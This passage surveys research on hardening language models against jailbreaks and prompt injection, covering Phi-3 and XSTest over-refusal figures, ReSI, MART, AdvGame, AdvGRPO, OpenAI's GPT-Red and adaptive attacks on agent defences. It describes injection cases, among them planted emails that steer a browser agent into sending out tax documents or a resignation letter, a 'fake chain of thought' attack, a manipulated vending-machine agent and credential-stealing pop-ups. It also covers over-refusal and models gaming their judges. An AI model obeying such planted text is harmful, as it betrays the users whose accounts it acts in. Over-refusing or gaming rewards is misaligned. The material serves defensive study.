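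They also tested refusals with XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. An ideal model would refuse all of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
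| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Haider and colleagues read these figures as the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Phi-3-small, which refused 66 harmless prompts, fits that reading, but Llama 3 fits it badly. They describe Llama 3 as slightly better than Phi-3-medium, but it refused only six harmless prompts to Phi-3-medium's 31, and it also refused more of the harmful ones. Some of Phi-3-medium's over-refusal was therefore avoidable, at least in principle. The comparison has no figures for the Phi-3 models before their safety training, so it is unclear how much of the over-refusal came from the break-fix cycle.

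On a privacy test where 1 is the best score, two of the three models scored 0.926 and 0.993, while the largest scored lowest at 0.824. Phi-2, their predecessor, scored 0.568. Haider and colleagues caution that the benchmark containing this test mainly measures how well a model recognises a risk, not what it writes.

In August 2024 Microsoft announced Phi-3.5-MoE, which supports more languages. Fluent speakers tested it by hand in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. It usually refused direct requests for harmful content and resisted well-known jailbreaks in all four languages, but a role-play spread over several turns still got it to write fake news, along with hate speech and sexual and violent content, in every language. Dinan and colleagues had found something similar in 2019: their hardened classifier did worse on messages placed inside a conversation.

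The same red team spent two weeks testing Phi-4 and found several risky behaviours, which the developers addressed in further rounds of training. The team also ran an automated search for strings of text that broke Phi-3-medium, but the strings failed on Phi-4. That is encouraging, but the attack was not adaptive, because the team had not optimised the strings against Phi-4.

Developers can't assume that fixes made to one model will carry over to its successor. In Microsoft's own simulated conversations, jailbreaks drew a harmful response from Phi-4 less often than from Phi-3-medium (7.3% of the time, down from 11.1%), but requests to continue harmful text succeeded more often (3.6%, up from 1.0%). This isn't forgetting in the strict sense, because Phi-4 is a new model and not a further-trained version of Phi-3.

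### Automating the choice of repair

Haider and colleagues chose their training data and release candidates by judgement. ReSI, which Zheng and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and four universities published in October 2026, turns those choices into a search. A candidate repair is a recipe,

$$\rho = (\alpha,\ m,\ \lambda,\ h).$$

The first part, $\alpha$, is the share of successful attacks to take from each of three automated attackers; $m$ is the training method; $\lambda$ is the mixture of new, replayed and general examples; and $h$ covers settings such as the learning rate and number of training steps.

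There are three methods to choose from. One is supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests and their harmless twins. Another trains the model to criticise its own response and then label it safe or unsafe. The training examples for this don't contain a model refusal to imitate; Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the critiques, and ReSI keeps only those whose verdict matches the known label. The third is reinforcement learning with the reward

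$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} S(x,y) & \text{if the request is harmful,}\\ S(x,y)\,C(x,y) & \text{if it is harmless,}\end{cases}$$

where $S$ is 1 for a safe response and $C$ is 1 for a complete answer. Refusing a harmless request, even in part, therefore earns nothing. The model writes eight responses to each request, and training favours the better ones. ReSI drops a request if all eight earn the same reward, since there is then nothing to choose between.

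Fully training with every combination of attacker and method would take a lot of compute, so each round begins with pilot trials. ReSI trains briefly on 512 successful attacks for each attacker-method pair, then ranks the pairs by how much attack success falls on 128 requests kept out of training. It can also run one larger pilot for an attacker that produced only a modest gain at first but has many more successful attacks available. ReSI then runs full training with the two best pairs, using all the successful attacks from each pair's attacker.

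Each fully trained candidate, $M'$, then faces the acceptance test already described, known as the gate. With $V$ for the validation attacks, $\mathrm{BC}$ for the share of harmless requests the model fully answers and $\mathrm{IF}$ for its accuracy at following instructions, the default conditions are

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{ASR}(M',V) &< \mathrm{ASR}(M_t,V),\\ \mathrm{BC}(M') &\ge \mathrm{BC}(M_0)-0.03,\\ \mathrm{IF}(M') &\ge \mathrm{IF}(M_0)-0.03.\end{aligned}$$

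The check on harmless requests uses only 50 prompts, each worth two percentage points. A candidate passes the check if it refuses at most one more prompt than the original model did. With so few prompts, the result in a close case could easily be due to chance.

When a model fails a check, ReSI revises the training recipe to address that failure. If the model refuses too much, ReSI adds harmless counterparts to the harmful prompts. If it follows instructions less well, ReSI adds ordinary tasks or trains more gently. If attack success barely falls, ReSI adds attacks from another source. It can revise each recipe up to three times, and a candidate that passes after supervised fine-tuning can go on to reinforcement learning.

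In Qwen's second round, for example, the pilots worked best with examples from an attacker called JailbreakSkill. They left 16% of attacks succeeding on H-CoT, a set that tampers with a model's reasoning about safety, compared with 30% for the two alternatives. Full training on about four times as many examples raised attack success on H-CoT to 26% and left instruction following at 92%, six points below the original model, so the gate rejected the candidate. ReSI then continued training the rejected version with reinforcement learning. After 20 steps, attack success on H-CoT was 4% and instruction following was back to 96%, so the model passed. After 50 steps, attack success had risen to 8%, so the researchers kept the 20-step version.

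The loop stops when no candidate passes or when it reaches a preset limit on rounds. The model can still have failures in either case. For Safin-1, one of the four models, the loop stopped after one successful round, with more than two-fifths of X-Teaming attacks still working.

### What survived the gate

X-Teaming, the strongest test in the study, plans a conversation of up to seven turns for each of 159 harmful behaviours and adapts to the replies. Zheng and colleagues did not use it for training or for choosing between candidates. Its average success rate across the four models fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. The table also gives results for two tests of knowledge and reasoning, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and one of instruction following.

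| Model | X-Teaming success | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 80.50% → 16.98% | 83.84% → 86.87% | 85.70% → 84.90% | 94.48% → 93.17% |
| Ministral | 100% → 27.67% | 71.21% → 66.16% | 73.40% → 70.10% | 86.45% → 84.77% |
| DeepSeek | 98.74% → 37.74% | 87.37% → 88.38% | 87.20% → 86.30% | 95.76% → 93.69% |
| Safin-1 | 64.78% → 43.40% | 72.22% → 73.74% | 77.10% → 79.40% | 90.05% → 88.25% |

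The models mostly kept their general abilities. Instruction following declined in all four, but within the gate's tolerance. Ministral had the clearest losses, in reasoning and knowledge, which the gate doesn't test. Its five-point drop on GPQA-Diamond is only ten questions, and each comparison uses a single run. But Ministral also scored lower on both tests when Zheng and colleagues trained it with two rival methods, so the loss is probably real.

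These results come from the researchers themselves, and some of the tests overlap with the data used in the search. H-CoT success fell from between 72% and 100% to between 0% and 18%, but some H-CoT attacks had helped to select the updates, as had some of the tests for over-refusal and instruction following. The X-Teaming results deserve more weight because X-Teaming attacks were not used in this way. However, the search was not always necessary to reduce X-Teaming's success. MAGIC, a rival method that trains an attacker and a defender together, also brought the rate for Qwen down to 16.98%, although that version of Qwen answered fewer harmless requests.

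The scoring was also lenient. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. A response rated 4 contains explicitly prohibited content, but it counted as a defence and never entered the training set as a failure. The same rule applied before and after training, so the attack success rates can still be compared, but the hardened models' rate of 31.45% probably understates how often they write prohibited material. Zheng and colleagues also don't break the results down by type of harm, so a large average fall could hide a small one for requests to expose personal details or write fake news.

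*Safin-1.5* applied ReSI to a version of Safin-1 stripped of hazardous knowledge. The share of harmless requests that the model fully answered fell from 95.2% to 86.8%, a loss of 8.4 points, which is well beyond ReSI's usual tolerance. The original Safin-1 answered 88.4%, so the loss measured from that model is only 1.6 points and would pass. How much the gate protects therefore depends on which model developers choose as $M_0$. Fine-tuning with A3 alone did more damage, cutting the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction from 92.6% to 72.5%.

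### People and thresholds

The two cycles automate different parts of the work.

| | Phi-3 break-fix cycle | ReSI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | People and PyRIT | Three automated attackers |
| Judging attacks | Automated scores, which people check | GPT-4o |
| Choosing the repair | Training team | Pilot trials and rule-based revisions, with GPT-4o as research agent |
| Guard against regression | Quality and safety tests on every version, then staff judgement | Fixed limits on losses from $M_0$ |

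ReSI's limits are easier to inspect because the recipe includes the largest loss the researchers would accept. Haider and colleagues say they monitored several measures of quality but give no numerical threshold. A fixed limit is also harder to relax when a release is due, but Ministral's results suggest that it protects only the abilities someone chose to measure.

Microsoft's red team could look beyond the list. Its testers considered ambiguous cases and asked whether a response might make users uncomfortable or lead them to trust it too much. These questions matter for misinformation because a confident false answer may not break any written rule. Such judgements are slow to make and hard to reproduce.

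ReSI also relies heavily on a single model, GPT-4o, to judge which attacks succeeded, help choose the revisions, and score attacks and refusals in the final tests. If GPT-4o misses a kind of falsehood during training, it will probably miss it in the final tests too.

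## Training attacker and defender against each other

An attacker that helped to harden one version of a model may be useless against the next. Hu and colleagues dealt with this by retraining their attacker after each round, whereas ReSI focuses on finding the best repair. If the attacker learns too, it has to find new attacks each time the target improves, and the developer gets new training data without anyone writing it.

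### The min-max objective

Let $\pi_\phi$ be an attacker with parameters $\phi$, and let the target, with parameters $\theta$, give response $y$ to attack $a$ with probability $p_\theta(y \mid a)$. For goals $g$ and judge $J$, the expected attack success rate is

$$V(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{g,\ a\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid g),\ y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid a)}\big[J(a,y)\big],$$

and the developer's problem is

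$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ V(\theta,\phi).$$

The inner maximum is the success rate of the best possible attacker against a given target. Minimizing over targets then gives the target for which this rate is lowest. Nobody can compute the inner maximum for a language model, so developers train one attacker, $\hat\phi$, and measure $V(\theta,\hat\phi)$. This is a lower bound on the inner maximum, since $V(\theta,\hat\phi) \le \max_\phi V(\theta,\phi)$.

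The training has two main forms. In alternating rounds, the developer trains the attacker against a frozen target, then freezes the attacker and trains the target. In simultaneous self-play, both models learn from the same encounters. (Self-play originally meant a model playing against itself, but OpenAI also uses the term for separate models that train together.) Alternation gives each model a fixed opponent, but the attacker may spend a whole round exploiting a weakness that a small repair would close. Simultaneous training closes that weakness sooner, but the reward keeps shifting because the opponent keeps changing.

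The attacker and target can repeat the same cycle of attacks and defences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target can guard well against either role-play or forged authority, but learning one defence makes it lose the other. Attacks succeed 10% of the time where the target is guarded and 60% where it isn't. The attacker learns role-play, the target learns to resist it, the attacker switches to forged authority, and the target switches too. A developer who measures only after each repair will report a 10% success rate every time, although the next attacker will reach 60%. The only equilibrium is a mixture, in which the attacker uses each style half the time and succeeds 35% of the time whichever defence the target has. A target that retains both defences ends the cycle and keeps the attacker's success rate at 10%, which is one reason to keep old attacks in the training data.

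Training can also collapse. A target that earns reward only for resisting attacks can learn to refuse everything. The attacker can settle on one trick, as Perez and colleagues' attacker did with its "invisible" questions. The target can also become so strong so early that the attacker never succeeds and gets no reward to learn from.

### MART

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) at Meta alternated between training an attacker and training a target, using a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They started with about 2,400 adversarial prompts written by people and kept roughly 700 for testing. In each round, the attacker took prompts that had worked before and wrote similar ones. Two scoring models rated the target's replies, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The team then trained the attacker on the prompts that drew unsafe replies and the target on the replies that scored well on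 both measures.

The target therefore learned mostly from attacks it had already handled well, whereas the usual cycle trains it on its failures. The researchers needed extra steps to get enough good replies. In the first round, they added a safety instruction to the prompt, collected the safer replies that resulted, and trained the target to give such replies without the instruction. In the last round, they sampled several replies to each attack and kept one that passed.

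The table shows the share of replies that the safety model rated as violations.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the starting set | 31.38% | 15.43% | 10.11% | 5.85% | 4.79% |
| Anthropic's harmful prompts | 26.73% | 15.05% | 9.99% | 7.31% | 6.92% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.74% | 31.89% | 20.33% | 10.21% |

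Between rounds 1 and 2, violations on both fixed tests fell by about a third, but the attacker's own prompts worked slightly more often than before. The fixed tests alone would not have shown that the attacker was keeping up. It then fell behind, and by round 4 only about one prompt in ten succeeded. That left too few successes for another round, so the researchers stopped. They suggested adding other attack methods or human testers to go further. Their stopping point shows that this attacker had run out of useful attacks, but the target may still have had weaknesses.

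The headline result, an 84.7% fall in violations on the held-out prompts, is based on scores from the same safety model that selected the training data. Human raters put the fall at 53.7%, from 17.2% of replies to 8.0%. The target model may have learned to write replies that the safety model scores as safe, but that may not fully explain the gap, because the raters also found about twice as many violations as the safety model did in replies from ChatGPT, which had no part in this training. Helpfulness scores on the researchers' own test fell by 3% to 4% between the first and last rounds.

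### AdvGame and AdvGRPO

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the attacker should not simply aim for the opposite of what the defender aims for. Their method, AdvGame, which they first released in December 2025, trains both models together. It starts from a request, $s$, of a known class, $c$, either harmful or harmless. The attacker rewords the request without changing its meaning, and the defender answers. Each model maximises its own reward, less a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

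$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\!\left[R_{\text{att}} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a\mid c,s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid c,s)}\right], \qquad \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\!\left[R_{\text{def}} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid a)}\right].$$

Setting $R_{\text{att}} = -R_{\text{def}}$ and dropping the penalties would give a min-max problem again. Paulus and colleagues reject that choice because the attacker could win too easily by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. In AdvGame the attacker earns reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The attacker therefore has to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful, so the defender trains on both kinds and can't win by refusing everything.

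They also keep the two models' parameters separate. An earlier method, Self-RedTeam, trains one model to play both roles. They consider this self-defeating because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is unsafe as a defender.

The judge in AdvGame picks the better of two responses. Paulus and colleagues expected this to be more reliable than giving a numerical score. The attacker and defender then train on these choices with a version of DPO. To steady the training, AdvGame generates attacks and responses with a running average of each model's recent parameters instead of the latest ones.

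Removing these parts one at a time roughly shows how much a learning attacker contributes. The figures are attack success rates against the defender, Qwen2.5-7B, on three fixed sets of jailbreaks.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the required format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
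| No averaging of parameters | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training against a learning attacker nearly halved attack success on WildJailbreak but barely changed it on HarmBench. The judge and the averaging had much larger effects. Fixed tests like these may understate the value of a learning attacker, but a poorly designed training game can weaken the defender far more than a learning attacker strengthens it.

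Paulus and colleagues also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same request, and found it unstable. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study from June 2026, got it to work. In their method, AdvGRPO, the attacker and defender take turns, with ten training steps each. For response $i$ in a group, and for each kind of reward $c$, the method computes

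$$z_{c,i} = \frac{r_{c,i} - \mu_c}{\sigma_c},$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that reward. It then adds the standardised scores with chosen weights. Without this step, a reward that varies a lot would drown out one that varies a little.

The attacker receives one reward for drawing a harmful reply and another for writing a coherent attack that follows its instructions. The defender receives $1-A$ on harmful goals, where $A$ is the attacker's reward for the reply, and a helpfulness score on harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues added hard rules to keep the models from exploiting these rewards. The attacker gets no reward for a prompt that itself answers the harmful request, and the defender gets none for answering an English request mostly in a non-Latin script, which could fool the judge.

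They also trained the attacker alone before the joint training began. When both models started from scratch, the defender dominated, since refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Over three runs of each version, skipping the attacker's initial training raised average attack success on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, although results varied widely between runs. Switching which model was trained after every step instead of every ten made little difference, with average attack success at 22.9%, well within the normal variation. All the versions trained stably, so GRPO does not seem inherently unstable.

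Both studies hardened Qwen2.5-7B, but their tests don't line up. The AdvGRPO column shows the version trained against a larger, 14-billion-parameter attacker.

| Test | AdvGame, before → after | AdvGRPO, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks that succeeded | 31.6% → 4.7% | 18.8% → 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | 69.6% → 8.5% | 85.9% → 21.2% |
| DAN attacks that succeeded | 36.3% → 10.3% | 39.3% → 24.0% |
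| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100% → 94.4% | 99.2% → 88.8% |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 82.4% → 81.2% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues copied AdvGame's scores from the earlier paper and concluded that their own method preserves answers to XSTest better. But the unhardened model scored 13 points higher in their tests than in the earlier paper, and each hardened version lost two points or less from its own starting point. AdvGame looks stronger on WildJailbreak and DAN, but Paulus and colleagues trained on plain harmful requests from WildJailbreak, while Bullwinkel and colleagues took theirs from another collection.

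In both studies, models that resisted more attacks sometimes also refused more harmless requests. With a smaller, 7-billion-parameter attacker, AdvGRPO's defender answered 95.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 88.8% with the larger one, but let through 31.7% of the attacks. AdvGame made a Llama model refuse far more. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues call the general effect on compliance a slight decrease, which is hard to reconcile with this model's refusal of about 30% of harmless requests.

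AdvGRPO's attackers also became repetitive. The researchers tried two methods that keep a model's wording varied, but one helped only slightly and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. Because an attacker can reword the same trick indefinitely, they propose rewarding new strategies, much as Beutel and colleagues rewarded differences in style. The AdvGRPO researchers suspect that the narrow range of attacks explains the defender's weakness on DAN.

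### Data theft through a browser agent

Refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, but not to a prompt injection. If a user asks an assistant to summarise unread email and one message contains a planted instruction, the assistant should still summarise the email without following that instruction.

Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has an agent mode in which ChatGPT reads pages, clicks and types for the user, often inside accounts where the user is logged in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker sends an email instructing the agent to forward the user's tax documents to them. The attacker doesn't need a password because the agent can already open the files. They only need the agent to read their text, which could be in an email, a calendar invitation, a shared document or any web page.

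OpenAI trained an attacker by reinforcement learning to find such attacks before outsiders do. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator runs the browser agent on it, and the attacker receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It can revise the injection and retry several times before submitting it. Seeing the agent's reasoning gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't. The attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks of dozens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

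When a new class of attack succeeds, OpenAI starts what it calls a rapid response loop. It trains an updated agent against its best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently work. It also uses the records of those attacks to improve the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in its context. Staff can also add new techniques they see criminals using. In December 2025, OpenAI released an agent retrained through this loop to all Atlas users. The announcement included no attack success rates, so it doesn't show how much safer the agent became.

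### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends this approach to many kinds of agent. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. *GPT-Red* describes each training step:

1. The system picks a task, such as researching a question on the web, and one of several defenders.
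2. It picks a place where the attacker may write, such as one email or search result, and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, sees the results and submits a final attack.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something that a real outsider could not control. A rejected attack earns nothing.
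5. The defender meets the submitted attack partway through its task and carries on from there.
6. GPT-Red earns reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's task. Both models then update.

The defender loses its second reward if it abandons the task, which discourages refusal. Using a variety of defenders discourages the attacker from repeating itself. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often used a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders that were strong in different ways, it had to look for each one's weakness. Attacks that an early version of the attacker found against one of nine defenders often failed against the others.

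OpenAI also looked for cycling by matching attackers from different points in a training run with defenders from different points. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders. With cycling, as in the earlier invented example, they would have got worse against old defenders as they specialised in new ones. In a controlled comparison, defenders trained against a learning attacker were also more robust than those trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could rehearse. These experiments used a smaller defender and direct injections, in which a chat message tries to override the developer's instructions. They are good evidence for self-play but don't cover the theft of data through emails and web pages.

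According to the announcement of *GPT-Red*, OpenAI finished training the attacker through self-play and then had it write injections for GPT-5.6 to train on. GPT-5.6, the model that the public uses, therefore went through a more ordinary round of hardening.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker. On an internal copy of a 2025 red-teaming competition, it found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Some of the gap comes from practice. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when it had to write a single attack without practice, and much better when it could test drafts on the defender, though still not as well as GPT-Red. The researchers add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try.

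Two other tests come closer to real use. On ten data theft tasks it had not trained on, GPT-Red attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. It matched GPT-5.5 on the easier tasks and kept making progress on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled. It also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

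One attack GPT-Red discovered was the "fake chain of thought". Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and this attack imitates that reasoning so that the target mistakes the attacker's instruction for its own conclusion. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the version of GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's announcement. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an outside team came up with a very similar attack at around the same time, during a public contest to find flaws in one of OpenAI's open models.

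### How low is GPT-5.6's failure rate?

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The test used settings that OpenAI had kept out of training, so the model could not simply have memorised the answers. But GPT-Red also supplied attacks for that training, and it may reuse the same tricks in new settings. The figure also excludes indirect injections, the kind an email thief would use.

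OpenAI's other tests of GPT-5.6 give much less uniform results.

| Attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections in held-out settings | 0.05% succeeded |
| Human-written indirect injections from the 2025 competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
| New indirect injections that GPT-Red wrote for the same scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% succeeded |
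| Held-out indirect attacks, datasets and types of task | The model defended itself in just over 50% to 89% of cases |

The "under 23%" figure comes from MIT Technology Review, which gives more than 90% for GPT-5 on the same attacks. The last row is the hardest test, partly by design. OpenAI ranked a pool of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also tested the model on coding agents, an area it had left out of this training. Grading errors and ambiguous cases keep some of these scores below 100% for any model. Even so, the scores show that a company could truthfully report a failure rate of 0.05% or more than 10%, depending on which attacks it chose.

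The under-4% figure is probably the most useful one for data theft. The attack was adaptive, since GPT-Red could rehearse against GPT-5.6, and the model had none of the outside safeguards that protect the finished product. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the rate at about 3.8% and points out that many attacks would still get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

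It is still a lower bound in the sense of the min-max objective, because GPT-Red was trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, although it could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself might do better, as MART's attacker did in its second round. OpenAI expects its more robust models to help train stronger attackers, so its next round should test this. GPT-Red has also had less training on long conversations and images, both of which human attackers can use.

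The results also do not isolate GPT-Red's contribution, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways and OpenAI had already used earlier versions of the attacker on the models in between. The company says that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

All the success rates come from OpenAI's own tests. Outsiders can't repeat those tests with GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it internal, sensibly, since it would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that the results looked "very promising", but she was commenting on the published figures and had not replicated them. An independent test would need attackers that OpenAI had not trained, with enough access to GPT-5.6 to adapt to it.

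When it updated Atlas in December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Later results are compatible with that, and *GPT-Red* calls robustness "far from solved". An agent that reads email takes in text that anyone can write, and training makes it less likely to obey that text but doesn't guarantee that it never will. OpenAI therefore advises people to check what the agent is about to do before they confirm a purchase or an email, and to keep it logged out of accounts it doesn't need. Limiting access helps even when a malicious message persuades the agent, because it can't forward the tax documents if it can't open them.

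## How to tell whether a round worked

GPT-5.6's failure rate depended heavily on which attacks OpenAI counted, and every developer must make a similar choice at the end of a round. As in the invented company's results, repeating the attacks used in training shows only whether the training worked on them, while held-out attacks of the same kind show whether the model learned more than the wording of the training attacks. Repeating attacks from earlier rounds shows whether the training undid a previous repair. New kinds of attack show whether the repair extends to methods the training didn't cover, which is why Zheng and colleagues kept X-Teaming out of ReSI's search.

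Testers usually prepare attacks in advance, without considering how the new defence works. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps revising the attack until it succeeds or the budget runs out. A low attack success rate is therefore more convincing with an adaptive attacker than with prepared attacks, but it still depends on the attacker's skill and budget.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

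*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, showed how much this difference matters. The researchers attacked 12 published defences, most with previously reported attack success rates near zero. Three add protective instructions to the model's prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are filters that look for malicious text, and two rely on a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

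The researchers chose an attack method to suit each defence. RPO, which adds instructions, let through 98% of attacks. Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which both use training, failed every time. Data Sentinel, a hidden check, also failed every time, although its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

The researchers tested the other eight on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent may read planted instructions. The fixed attack was a standard template that comes with AgentDojo. The adaptive attack was an automated search that could query the defended system up to 800 times per task.

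| Model and defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| with Spotlighting (instructions) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| with Prompt Sandwiching (instructions) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| with PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| with Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| with Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
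| with PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| with MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| after MetaSecAlign training | 5% | 96% | 73% |

MetaSecAlign is the closest of these to a round of defensive fine-tuning. Its designers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with the template, but the search found a successful attack on 96% of the tasks. Either of the two lower figures alone would have suggested that the training had nearly solved the problem.

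Part of that gap arises because the search needed only one success in up to 800 queries, whereas the fixed test used a single template. The fairer comparison is with the undefended Llama model, on which the same search succeeded every time. The training lowered that rate by only four percentage points, but it raised the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

A fixed test can also be too easy to show whether a defence helps. The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. The search succeeded on 75% of the tasks when GPT-5 Mini had no defence and 47% when it had Spotlighting. This doesn't quite fit Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that added instructions don't improve robustness, although they also found that the search varied a lot from run to run.

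They argue more broadly that a model trained on a fixed set of attacks can learn that set without learning to resist attacks in general, because the set is small compared with what an attacker can try. In earlier work on image classifiers, training produced real robustness only when it kept generating new attacks against the current model, and only against the kinds of attack it generated. This supports using attackers that learn, such as GPT-Red, but it doesn't show that they are enough. Data Sentinel still failed, even though its designers had trained it with a min-max objective.

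The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favoured people because there were many of them. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. The contest gives developers a reason to keep human testers, but it doesn't show that a typical tester is better than a program.

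### Web agents

A convincing pop-up can lead a web agent such as the one in Atlas to type a password into the wrong site. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences for two types of agent, one that sees only screenshots and one that also reads the page's code. The pop-ups looked like ordinary notices and gave no sign of where their buttons led. An attack succeeded if the agent entered login details, granted a permission or downloaded a file before the defence intervened.

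The adaptive attacker could try up to 10 versions of each page. The researchers then ran the chosen version three more times, so a lucky result during the search couldn't count as a success. On average, adaptive attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time against 10 defences for the screenshot agent and 91.99% against 11 defences for the other agent.

These averages make adaptation look more important than it was for most of the defences. The results for the fixed pages average about 78% and 81% because most of the defences had already failed, so adaptation mattered most for the few that had seemed to work. Several of the defences that failed had stopped nearly all attacks in an older test whose pop-ups stated the malicious task openly, so a new kind of attack was enough to defeat them.

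| Defence and agent | Fixed pages | Adaptive pages |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, page-code agent | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard, screenshot agent | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense, screenshot agent | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, screenshot agent | 60.9% | 88.3% |

Both agents used the same 8-billion-parameter model. Without a defence, about 90% of the fixed attacks succeeded against it. A more careful model might do better, but pages that had worked on this model also worked, unchanged, on two others between 84% and 95% of the time on average. An attacker can therefore develop pages against one agent and use them on another.

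### What a clean test can prove

A hardened model may resist every attack in a test. Suppose each attack has the same probability, $p$, of succeeding, and that the attempts are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't affect the chance of another. The probability that $n$ attacks all fail is $(1-p)^n$. After 300 attempts without a success, the usual 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

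$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The true rate could therefore still be about 1%. The upper bound is roughly $3/n$ after $n$ attempts without a success, so showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 such attempts.

Even a rate that low may be too high if attackers can try often. At 0.05% per attempt, the figure OpenAI reported for GPT-Red's direct injections, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is

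$$1-(1-0.0005)^{1000} \approx 0.39.$$

A defence can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks and still fail. On one task in the human contest, the MELON defence cut the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its reasoning mode on, from 11.1% to 0.4%. At that lower rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within 173 tries and a more than 99% chance within 10,000.

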